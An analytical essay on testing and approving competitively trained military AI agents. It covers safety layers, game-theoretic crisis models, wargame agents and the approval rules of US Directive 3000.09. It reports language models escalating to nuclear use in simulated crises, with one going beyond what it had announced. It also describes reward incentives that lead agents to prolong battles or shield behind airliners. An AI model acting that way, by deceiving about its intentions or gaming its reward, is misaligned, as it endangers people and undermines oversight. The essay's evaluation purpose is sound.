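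The safety layer also needs an accurate aircraft position. Search notes that without GPS, an aircraft's inertial navigation can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or worse. After half an hour, a geofence could be about 2,400 feet out of place. An enemy who jams GPS near a border would be attacking the safety layer as well as the agent, and the layer would still show a positive margin after the aircraft had crossed.

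Avoiding other aircraft is harder still. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that prevents both collisions and boundary crossings, and tested it in simulation. Their guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command the layer gives, and they acknowledge that clipping commands to what the aircraft can do would lose it. Guardrails avoids this problem by relying on a backup manoeuvre that stays within the aircraft's limits, but its flights didn't include collision avoidance.

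Hobbs and colleagues planned a flight test of collision avoidance for an uncrewed wingman. They assumed daylight, good weather, no other traffic nearby and a lead aircraft that deviates only slightly from a planned manoeuvre. These are sensible conditions for a first test. An enemy fighter won't keep to a planned manoeuvre, so a guarantee against colliding with it would need a limit on what it can do in the next few seconds.

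The enemy can also exploit the safety layer, because its backup manoeuvre is predictable. An opponent who forces the aircraft towards its altitude floor or a geofence knows roughly what the aircraft will do next. Testers should therefore train attackers against the agent and the safety layer together, because the combination may have weaknesses that neither has alone. The developer can also train the agent with the layer switched on, an option that Hobbs and colleagues mention. Otherwise, the agent's commands will be overridden for the first time in a real fight.

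### Limits that the layer can't express

The model of the aircraft in the Guardrails flights has eight variables: three for orientation, three for position, one for roll rate and one for the g it is pulling. A designer can use these to set an altitude floor or a border, but not to forbid attacks on civilians, because none of them indicates whether a vehicle below is an ambulance.

Adding a variable for "lawful target" or "surrendering" wouldn't solve this. Some part of the system would have to estimate its value from sensors and intelligence, and the system would then enforce the limit using that value even if it was wrong. People can agree on what an altimeter should read, even if it is slightly inaccurate, but they may disagree about whether an attack is lawful, because that may depend on the expected harm to civilians and the military value of the target.

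Designers can still encode some cruder rules, such as a no-fire zone around a hospital whose coordinates they know, or a block on releasing a weapon until a person approves. The safe fallback for the second rule is easy to specify, since the weapon stays on the aircraft. The layer would confirm that somebody had given approval, but that person would still decide whether to fire. The pilot also made that decision in the 2025 Gripen flights, where Centaur cued the pilot to fire instead of firing itself.

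## Judging agents that play whole campaigns and nuclear crises

A safety layer such as Guardrails enforces limits that instruments can measure, like altitude or distance from a border, but no instrument shows a commander in a border crisis how close the other side is to war. Developers nevertheless train agents to command whole forces in simulated campaigns, and researchers have put language models in charge of fictional nuclear states to see what they do.

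In a campaign, unlike a dogfight, most of the enemy's forces are out of sight, so an agent has to act on what it remembers and infers. The consequences of a decision may also arrive much later. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its size, so an agent trained that way has almost no reason to avoid provoking retaliation that far in the future.

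Both sides can also lose, as in the collision example, but in a nuclear crisis their shared loss can be far larger than anything either side could win.

### A crisis game

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a province. Each must press its claim or yield without seeing the other's choice. The table gives A's points first.

| | B yields | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A presses | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

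If B presses with probability p, A averages (1 − p) − 10p points by pressing and −p by yielding. These are equal when p is 1/10, so in the symmetric equilibrium, where both sides use the same strategy, each presses 10% of the time. Both press in 1% of crises, and each side averages −0.1 points.

If the penalty for war is c points instead of 10, the same calculation gives p = 1/c, so the designer's estimate of the penalty determines how often the agents risk a war. Suppose the correct penalty is 1,000 points and the designer wrote 10. Agents that learn the equilibrium will press 100 times too often, and both will press in one crisis in 100 instead of one in a million.

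If each side is now scored by its advantage over the other, pressing gives A +2 instead of 0 when B yields, and 0 instead of −2 when B presses. Pressing is two points better whatever B does, so both sides press every time and end at −10 on the original scale. Their relative scores are 0, the same as if both had yielded.

An agent that always presses plays the relative-score game perfectly, because no opponent can score above 0 against it. It would therefore pass an exploitability test based on that score, even though it goes to war in every crisis when it plays a copy of itself.

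Even a partly relative score does damage. Suppose each side's reward is its own points minus k times the other's. The symmetric equilibrium becomes

p = (1 + k) / (10(1 − k)),

up to a maximum of 1, which it reaches when k is about 0.82.

| Weight k on the other side's points | Each side presses | Both press | Average points per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | 17% | 3% | −0.3 |
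| 0.5 | 30% | 9% | −0.9 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 49% | −4.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | −10 |

A developer might pick k = 0.5 as a compromise between winning and avoiding disaster. It would make war nine times as common.

### Agents with no wars on their record

Scoring each side on its own points doesn't remove the danger, because the original game has two more equilibria. In each, one side always presses and the other always yields, and two separately trained policies may well converge to one of them.

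Suppose two governments each train a pair of agents, one to play each state, and each government keeps its own state's agent from a training run in which that agent always presses. Both agents have perfect records, gaining a point in every game without a war. When these two agents play each other, both press, and each loses 10 points every time.

An attacker trained in the usual way, with rewards for its own score, might miss this. Its best reply to an agent that always presses is to yield, so the agent wins every test. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would hurt the agent by raising its own score, but here it would have to accept −10 to inflict −10. The tester therefore also needs an attacker rewarded only for lowering the agent's score, as well as opponents from separate training runs.

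### Agents built to win wargames

Military researchers have trained wargame agents for several years. In their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021) used eight small scenarios on a board of hexagons, one of which set a Blue agent against a Red one. They report optimal or near-optimal play in each scenario.

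*Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a NATO paper by Chance, Pender and other engineers at the British consultancy Frazer-Nash, uses a much more detailed simulator, Command: Modern Operations, which several armed forces also use. They trained an agent to command the enemy, or Red, side so that planners could see how a Blue plan might fail. In their coastal scenario, two Blue tank groups and a frigate always advance the same way and take the area within an hour unless Red stops them. Red's forces include a frigate and six F-35C fighters.

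Red's battle score gave it 0.5 points for moving a unit, 5 for attacking one, and 100 for winning, plus a time bonus of 10,800 minus the number of steps taken. Red also earned a curiosity reward, which was larger the more the next state of the battle differed from a separate network's prediction. The agent trained on both rewards won 85% of 500 test battles. Agents trained on only one of them did worse. The agent trained on curiosity alone did slightly better than the one trained on the battle score alone, even though it had earned nothing for winning. This may be because Blue's fixed plan was easy to disrupt.

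The battle score also creates an incentive that the designers probably didn't want. Delaying victory by one step reduces the time bonus by 1 point, but an attack during that step earns 5. A Red force with ammunition to spare could therefore score more by prolonging a battle it was sure to win. The score includes no penalty for losing an aircraft.

The agent's 91% win rate, the paper's headline figure, comes from a simpler simulator called RET, in which Red aircraft had to stop Blue armour from capturing two bridges. A plan written by a person won 27% of the time. Red's units couldn't see the whole map, and the agent learned to protect the ground station that relayed satellite observations to them. It also learned to hold its aircraft at the edge of Blue's air defences until the aircraft assigned to suppress those defences could attack together. Chance and colleagues warn that a real commander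 might not accept the risks the agent took.

Blue didn't learn in either scenario, and the paper leaves training machines against each other in tournaments to future work. The engineers instead trained Red against a fixed Blue battle plan, much as the attacks on KataGo were trained against a frozen program. The 91% therefore mainly shows how exploitable that plan is in the simulator, which is useful to the officer who wrote it. A Blue commander who reacted to Red's moves might beat the same agent easily.

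### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps University's "Mindgame" tournament is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Military personnel and defence civilians play an AI opponent in Command Professional Edition, a version of the same simulator. This is a harder test because human opponents can adapt. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) lists two scenarios, one involving a battle between carrier groups and the other a drone swarm. No results were public in early December 2026.

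The opponent comes from Strategy Robot. Simonite (2019) reports in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* that Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University founded the company in 2018 to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for government use, including war games. The laboratory's poker program, Libratus, had beaten four top players in 2017. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, quotes the Marine Corps as saying that the agent uses "computational game-theory techniques" and adjusts its strategy during play. The quoted announcement doesn't describe how the agent was trained, so we can't tell from it whether self-play was involved.

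Success at poker is a good sign that AI can handle hidden information, since a poker player has to bluff and recognise bluffs. But poker's rules are exact, whereas the simulator's only approximate how real missiles and sensors behave.

The tournament's final standings could make the agent look much weaker than it is. MeriTalk reports that players must complete at least five games in each scenario, and that their ranking depends on their five best scores in each. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss 0. Someone who wins only one game in five but plays 25 times has a 58% chance of at least five wins, which would tie them with a player who never loses.

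The same rule makes the tournament a good search for weaknesses. Players aren't penalised for failed experiments, and they can face the agent repeatedly, which AlphaStar's anonymous opponents couldn't do. If a player finds a trick that works every time, that player's results should improve suddenly and stay better. Outsiders could see this only if the organisers published every game. Neither scenario tests whether the agent would have started the battle.

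### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied the decisions leaders make before and during a nuclear war. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played against each other as the leaders of two rival states loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

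On each turn, the two models moved simultaneously. Each assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in all but one of the games (95%) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The first figure may be slightly too high, because it appears to count any choice at or above "Limited Nuclear Use" on the ladder, and two of the higher options are only threats. Three times, a model made one of these threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

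No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they did so after only 25% of their opponents' nuclear threats and strikes.

Behaviour at low stakes was also a poor guide to behaviour at high stakes. On the lower part of the ladder, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, so a tester who had watched it only in minor disputes would have thought it reliable. In the middle part, where nuclear use begins, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

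### What the rules rewarded

Payne's game resembles the crisis game with relative scoring. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Both sides lost forces, but those losses didn't count directly towards victory. A state could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack if the other side didn't launch one too.

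This makes the absence of concessions less puzzling than Payne suggests. Under these rules, moving from "return to start" to a concession only widens the gap and gives up more territory. A concession could help only if the opponent eased off in response, which it had little reason to do. The briefings also discouraged concessions. One warned that backing down would drive allies away, and another that hesitating would mean annihilation.

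Another rule favoured nuclear use. Until someone used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat. Payne included this rule to keep threats distinct from actions, but it also meant a tactical strike increased the value of every later threat.

The models weren't being trained on this score, so it couldn't shape their behavior the way a reward shapes a dogfighting policy. They could still respond to their briefings and to seeing that they were losing territory. An agent trained to win this game would have a strong incentive to escalate, but that prediction comes from the game's rules, and Payne's experiment didn't test it.

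### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table excludes games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

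GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its five games without one (the five include a game against itself). Claude and Gemini had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2, and their predictions were badly wrong near the end.

The crisis game suggests why a deadline might matter. Suppose both sides have always yielded, and each expects that if it presses, the other will press in every later crisis. Pressing then gains one point now but loses one in each later crisis, since yielding is the best reply to a side that presses. If another crisis follows each one with probability δ, the expected number of later crises is δ/(1 − δ). When δ is above 1/2, this number is more than 1, so yielding gives a higher expected score than pressing. On a known final turn there are no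 later crises, so the reason for restraint disappears.

In Payne's game, a side that used nuclear weapons on the last turn faced no retaliation. Before one such strike, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover". In a real crisis, the other side can still retaliate after a deadline passes. A tester can check how much this difference matters by hiding the final turn from the agent, or by continuing the simulation past the deadline and scoring what happens.

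The deadline games also used different scenarios, some with much more alarming briefings, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Payne's appendix mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. This supports the deadline explanation, though a proper test would run every scenario with and without a deadline.

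Accidents also caused some of the escalation. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5% to 15% chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the model chose, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

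Payne sees this as a sign that GPT-5.2 kept some restraint under pressure. That's a fair reading of its choices, but not very reassuring. An agent that spends five turns one rung below all-out war, with a 10% chance each turn of escalating by accident, has a 41% chance of reaching it. A test of restraint should therefore record how much room for error an agent leaves, as well as whether it chooses the worst option.

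### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's results fit earlier work. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it.

League and Dawson (2026) expected the same in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but didn't find it at first. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let each side set its own agenda. The players avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In a second version, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which Red had an explicit objective of settling the dispute on its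 own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on a game's objectives rather than on the model's disposition. They contrast this with an argument by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that contains much more about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and a menu with 21 kinds of escalation may itself make players more likely to escalate.

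Objectives probably explain a lot, but Payne's games suggest they can't be the whole explanation. In the scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played it for 40 turns and never went further than saying they were considering nuclear weapons. Each pairing played the scenario only once or so, but the rules and briefings were the same.

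### How much weight the results can bear

The most common objection to such studies is that the scenarios are extreme. This is a strong reason not to treat the 95% figure as a forecast. In the first-strike briefing, Payne tells each leader that the enemy is about to launch and that only nuclear action can prevent destruction, so a model that attacks is partly following its instructions. The objection is weaker against comparisons between the models, which behaved differently despite receiving the same kinds of briefing.

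A second objection is that the models are out of date and the games are few. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three. The sample is too small to rank the models, but it does show a pattern in GPT-5.2, which reached the level of nuclear use in nine of its 13 games, including all eight with a deadline. If those nine had fallen at random, they would have included all eight deadline games only about 0.7% of the time. Something about the deadline games changed its behaviour, though the deadline itself may have been only part of the cause.

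The lack of a human baseline is a harder objection to answer. Payne compares the models with leaders since 1945, none of whom used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers. But people in wargames don't behave like leaders in real crises, and League and Dawson note that games bias players strongly towards action. The right comparison is with people playing Payne's game from the same briefings. If they also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the result would mostly be due to the game. Lamparth's comparison with experts is some evidence that people would use nuclear weapons less than the models did, though it involved a different scenario and older models.

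None of these studies is direct evidence about competitive training, because Payne didn't train the three models on the game, and League and Dawson don't describe training theirs. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human ratings of its answers, but can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Payne's study doesn't test whether training a model to win wargames would reduce that restraint.

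The closest evidence from agents that did train by competing is mixed. Wang and Soatto's wargame agents became passive when the score punished bad outcomes, so competition doesn't always produce aggression. Payne also cites work by Bakhtin and colleagues on Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and conquest. Their 2021 agent learned from scratch to play a version without messages between players, and their 2022 agent combined a language model with strategic reasoning. But Diplomacy has no outcome that ruins every player, so an agent's skill at the game is little evidence of how willing it would be to risk such an outcome.

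A direct test would use three copies of one language model. The first would train to win a crisis game scored on relative territory, and the second would train on the same game with its own side's losses included in the score. The third would get the same amount of training on something unrelated, to show how much change comes from extra training alone. The researchers would then test all three on new crises, with and without an assigned objective, and have people play the same crises. If only the first copy escalated more than before training, the relative score would be the likely cause. If the first two both did, the researchers would suspect the competition itself.

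## Approving a trained system for use

Before an air force can field a competitively trained agent, officials have to decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. In the United States, their main rulebook is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, but no new text seems to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what a developer has to show.

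### Which agents need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies.

One exemption from senior review could cover many dogfighting agents. A weapon counts as only semi-autonomous if a person has chosen the target, even if software then tracks the target and decides when to fire. The target can also be a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. On a plain reading, a pilot could point out four enemy fighters and let an agent like Falco decide how to attack them and when to shoot, without senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that if a tank formation scatters before drones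 reach it, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. The same problem could arise with fighters, which can scatter in seconds.

Another exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. An interceptor drone guarding an airbase would probably qualify. Exempt systems still need testing and a legal review.

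The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules. Outsiders can learn little about how the process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

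### What the tests have to show

The directive requires confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The most direct test is to train a new attacker against the weapon. But the directive doesn't specify how hard the testers must try, and the result can depend on their effort, as it did for the Go program that lost to a new attacker after nine rounds of defence.

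The word "practicable" is also open to interpretation. A developer may say that no enemy will have a copy of the software, while a tester who expects drones to crash on enemy territory will want to test against an attacker that has one. An approval should therefore describe the assumed attacker, including what access the attacker has to the agent and how much computing power the attacker can use.

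**Time and place.** An engagement has to stay within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, the weapon must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Instruments can measure time and position, so this is the easiest requirement to test, and run-time assurance can enforce much of it.

Breaking off a dogfight is dangerous, however, because the enemy may be right behind. An enemy who learns that the agent always leaves after three minutes can survive until then and attack when the agent turns for home. Testers should keep scoring the fight after the agent disengages, and developers should include the withdrawal in training so that the agent doesn't first practise it in combat.

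**Unintended engagements** include attacks on anyone or anything the commander didn't mean to target. The directive requires developers to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels", and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. That clarification is sensible, because penalties easily made Wang and Soatto's wargame agents passive. But the directive doesn't give a number for an acceptable level.

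Suppose officials set a limit of one unintended attack per 10,000 engagements. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is below that limit, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no unintended attacks. At the pace of Lockheed's 2026 sensor tests, which fitted 27 intercepts into eight flights, this would take almost 9,000 flights. Nearly all the evidence would therefore have to come from simulation, and it would count only if the simulator included things the agent mustn't hit, such as an airliner off its usual route or a friendly fighter with a broken transponder. Even then, there is no accepted way to convert a failure rate in simulation into a failure rate in war.

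The June memorandum also ordered standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days. These methods may supply some of the missing thresholds, but the memorandum allows them to be classified.

**Emergent behaviour.** The directive requires testers to analyse behaviour that nobody anticipated. They can search recorded fights for warning signs such as impossible physics and self-inflicted losses, but no test can establish that the search found everything.

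**Human judgment.** Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that this doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official nevertheless cited the directive when telling NOTUS that a human operator had always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. It adds that the United States told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

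Testers can still give trained operators the real controls and measure whether they notice a mistake and stop the agent in time. Operators probably can't do this in a close-range gunfight. Two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second cross the whole range of the AlphaDogfight gun in two and a half seconds. If an operator takes two seconds to recognise a mistake and the radio link adds a half-second delay, no time is left to stop the agent.

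A commander has to exercise judgment about such a fight beforehand, when deciding where to send the agent and under what limits. This works only if the commander knows roughly what the agent will do. Testers could describe a set of situations to commanders, ask them to predict the agent's behaviour, and then run simulations to check their predictions. Officials would still have to decide how many wrong predictions to accept.

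### The lawyers' review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a similar review. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full review before fielding.

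Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons already fall under laws that require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

Lawyers can review a bomb by looking at its accuracy and the size of its blast, but a trained agent has no comparable specification, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. The legal review therefore depends on the same incomplete tests as the safety review. Lawyers can compensate by approving the agent only for certain circumstances, such as fights over open sea far from civilian air routes.

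If a person chooses the target and fires, that person makes most of the legal judgments, but the way the agent flies can still break the law. Suppose a simulator includes airliners and penalises the enemy for hitting one. An agent could then learn to fly close to airliners for protection, although the law of war forbids using civilians as shields. Lawyers should review the agent's training as well as its performance, because the reward and the contents of the simulator would reveal this incentive.

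### Every update creates a new policy

When engineers fix ordinary software, they can often confine the change to one part of the program and concentrate their tests there, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour everywhere. Tang and colleagues' drone evader lost most of its skill with more training, so tests used to approve the early version would have been little help in predicting how the later one behaved.

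The directive makes frequent updates likely. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is reasonable, because an enemy who finds a weakness will keep using it until developers fix it. However, any change after the initial operational tests needs further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work, and responding faster to the enemy leaves less time for that testing.

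Some of the retesting rules also suit conventional software better than neural networks. They focus on new "operating states" and on changes in how the weapon moves between states. A missile might have states for searching, tracking and attacking, so an engineer can list them and see what has changed. A retrained dogfighting agent might have learned to make head-on passes even though its list of states is the same as before.

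A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, mission, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". A developer could argue that retraining the same network with the same code leaves the algorithm unchanged, while a tester could argue that the trained policy is the algorithm, so retraining changes it. Officials could avoid this dispute by writing behavioural limits into the original approval. They might, for instance, require a new review if an update makes the agent pass closer to friendly aircraft or raises the best attacker's win rate against it by more than a set amount.

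The simplest way to keep old test results valid is to freeze the agent, but that gives the enemy a fixed target to study. The X-62A programme could instead revise its agent and sometimes fly the new version within hours, because safety pilots and automatic safeguards protected the aircraft whichever version was flying. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot, but it can keep the same run-time assurance layer when the agent's policy changes. Most of the evidence for that layer's limits then still applies, unlike the evidence about the agent's skill and exploitability. Little is public about how the Air Force retests its uncrewed wingmen after a software change.

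Rerunning every simulated test on every version takes fairly little computing power, but a fixed set of tests becomes less reliable as a developer submits more versions. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Testers should keep some scenarios secret and train new attackers for each version. They can save computing power by training some of these from the previous attackers, as Wang and colleagues did when KataGo improved.

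The Pentagon is moving towards fewer repeat reviews of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This would avoid much unnecessary work on a net launcher or a radar. But when a learned system is retrained, testing is needed to find out whether the change created a new risk. The memo's provision for time-limited approvals suits learned systems better, because they would have to be reviewed again when the approval expires.

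Monitoring a system after it is fielded can catch some problems that tests miss. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty.

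### When two tested systems meet

A country can test its own agent thoroughly, but it probably can't get its rival's agent to test against. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compares the danger of such systems interacting to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to one another, then recovered most of the loss. Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons drive each other into a conflict before people can step in.

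In a simple model, two systems that each pass their tests can still fail when they face each other. Suppose each side responds to an enemy launch by launching a fixed multiple of the enemy's number of drones. Country A's system launches 1.5 drones for each enemy drone, and its testers run it against a scripted enemy that launches 0.5 for each of A's. Each full round of replies multiplies the number of A's drones by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so an opening launch of eight falls to about two after five rounds. The testers conclude that A's system calms a crisis.

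Country B has run the same tests on a similar system. When the two systems fight each other, each round multiplies the launches by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so eight drones become about 460 after five rounds. If each round takes ten seconds, the five rounds last 50 seconds. Exchanges grow whenever the product of the two multiples is above 1, and neither country can calculate that product because each knows only its own multiple.

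People usually reply that commanders and engagement limits would slow such a spiral, and the model partly supports this. Suppose A's system can launch no more than 20 drones without a commander's approval. It reaches that limit in the second round. B replies with 30 drones and then waits, because A has stopped. In the model, a limit on one side is enough to halt the exchange.

Real forces also move more slowly than stock trades, since aircraft have to cover distance and can run out of missiles. That gives people time to intervene in many crises, though perhaps not when two drone swarms are already within range of each other. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to autonomous cyber weapons, which have the fewest physical delays.

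But the limit leaves A outnumbered, with 20 drones facing 30, while its commander decides. A government that fears being outnumbered will want to raise the limit or remove it, and so will its rival. In 2010, a five-second pause in futures trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped prices recover because the exchange could stop everybody at once, but nobody can do this to two air forces. Their governments could agree on limits in advance, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

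Testers can at least vary how strongly the simulated enemy responds, instead of relying on one scripted enemy, and find the point at which exchanges start to grow. In the example, this happens when the enemy sends two drones in reply to every three of A's. A commander who knew this would have good reason to keep the limit.

### How long to wait for better evidence

Many US officials think that waiting is the greater danger. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg obtained. The doctrine concludes that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay. The argument against waiting is strongest for defensive weapons, because people may die in drone attacks on a base while it waits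 for officials to approve an interceptor.

The case for fielding an agent early is weaker if a mistake by the agent could start a war. Early fielding gains some military advantage, but the possible loss is much larger and falls on both sides.

In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the same officials, who lead a new programme for autonomous systems, write that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems expand. Combat tests a system against an adapting enemy better than any simulator can. But buying more of whatever wins is also selection by competition, with the budget replacing the reward used in training. Unless somebody counts near misses with friendly aircraft and attacks on the wrong target, a system could win despite being unsafe.

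People who want more evidence before approval don't necessarily oppose autonomous weapons. Hobbs and colleagues, who warned how long traditional verification of a neural network might take, were looking for a practical way to use one in flight. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, argues for caution on strategic grounds. In a letter to Hegseth, he warns that the United States could lose access to allied bases or airspace after an accident, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system (Gallego, 2026). Running the system against an attacker trained to provoke border crossings would be a good test for this vulnerability.

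Horowitz is less worried about the update to the directive, and told NOTUS that the military can be trusted to prioritise reliability. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but this is less protection against rare failures, which might not appear until long after the weapons enter service. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share safety test results with Congress, so outsiders could check whether this trust is justified.

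Others want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Countries have held talks for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Most members supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

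The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The effect on competitively trained agents depends on what "unpredictable" means. Nobody can foresee every turn an agent like Falco will make, and its ability to surprise an enemy is part of its value. A ban on weapons whose individual actions can't be foreseen would rule out almost every agent trained by self-play. If the ban covered only weapons whose effects can't be limited, an interceptor that attacks only drones, and only inside a geofence over open sea, might be legal.

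Enforcement would be difficult under either definition. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but have operated with a person approving each attack. An inspector could examine such a drone to confirm what it can do, but would need records of its use to find out whether anyone had approved its attacks.
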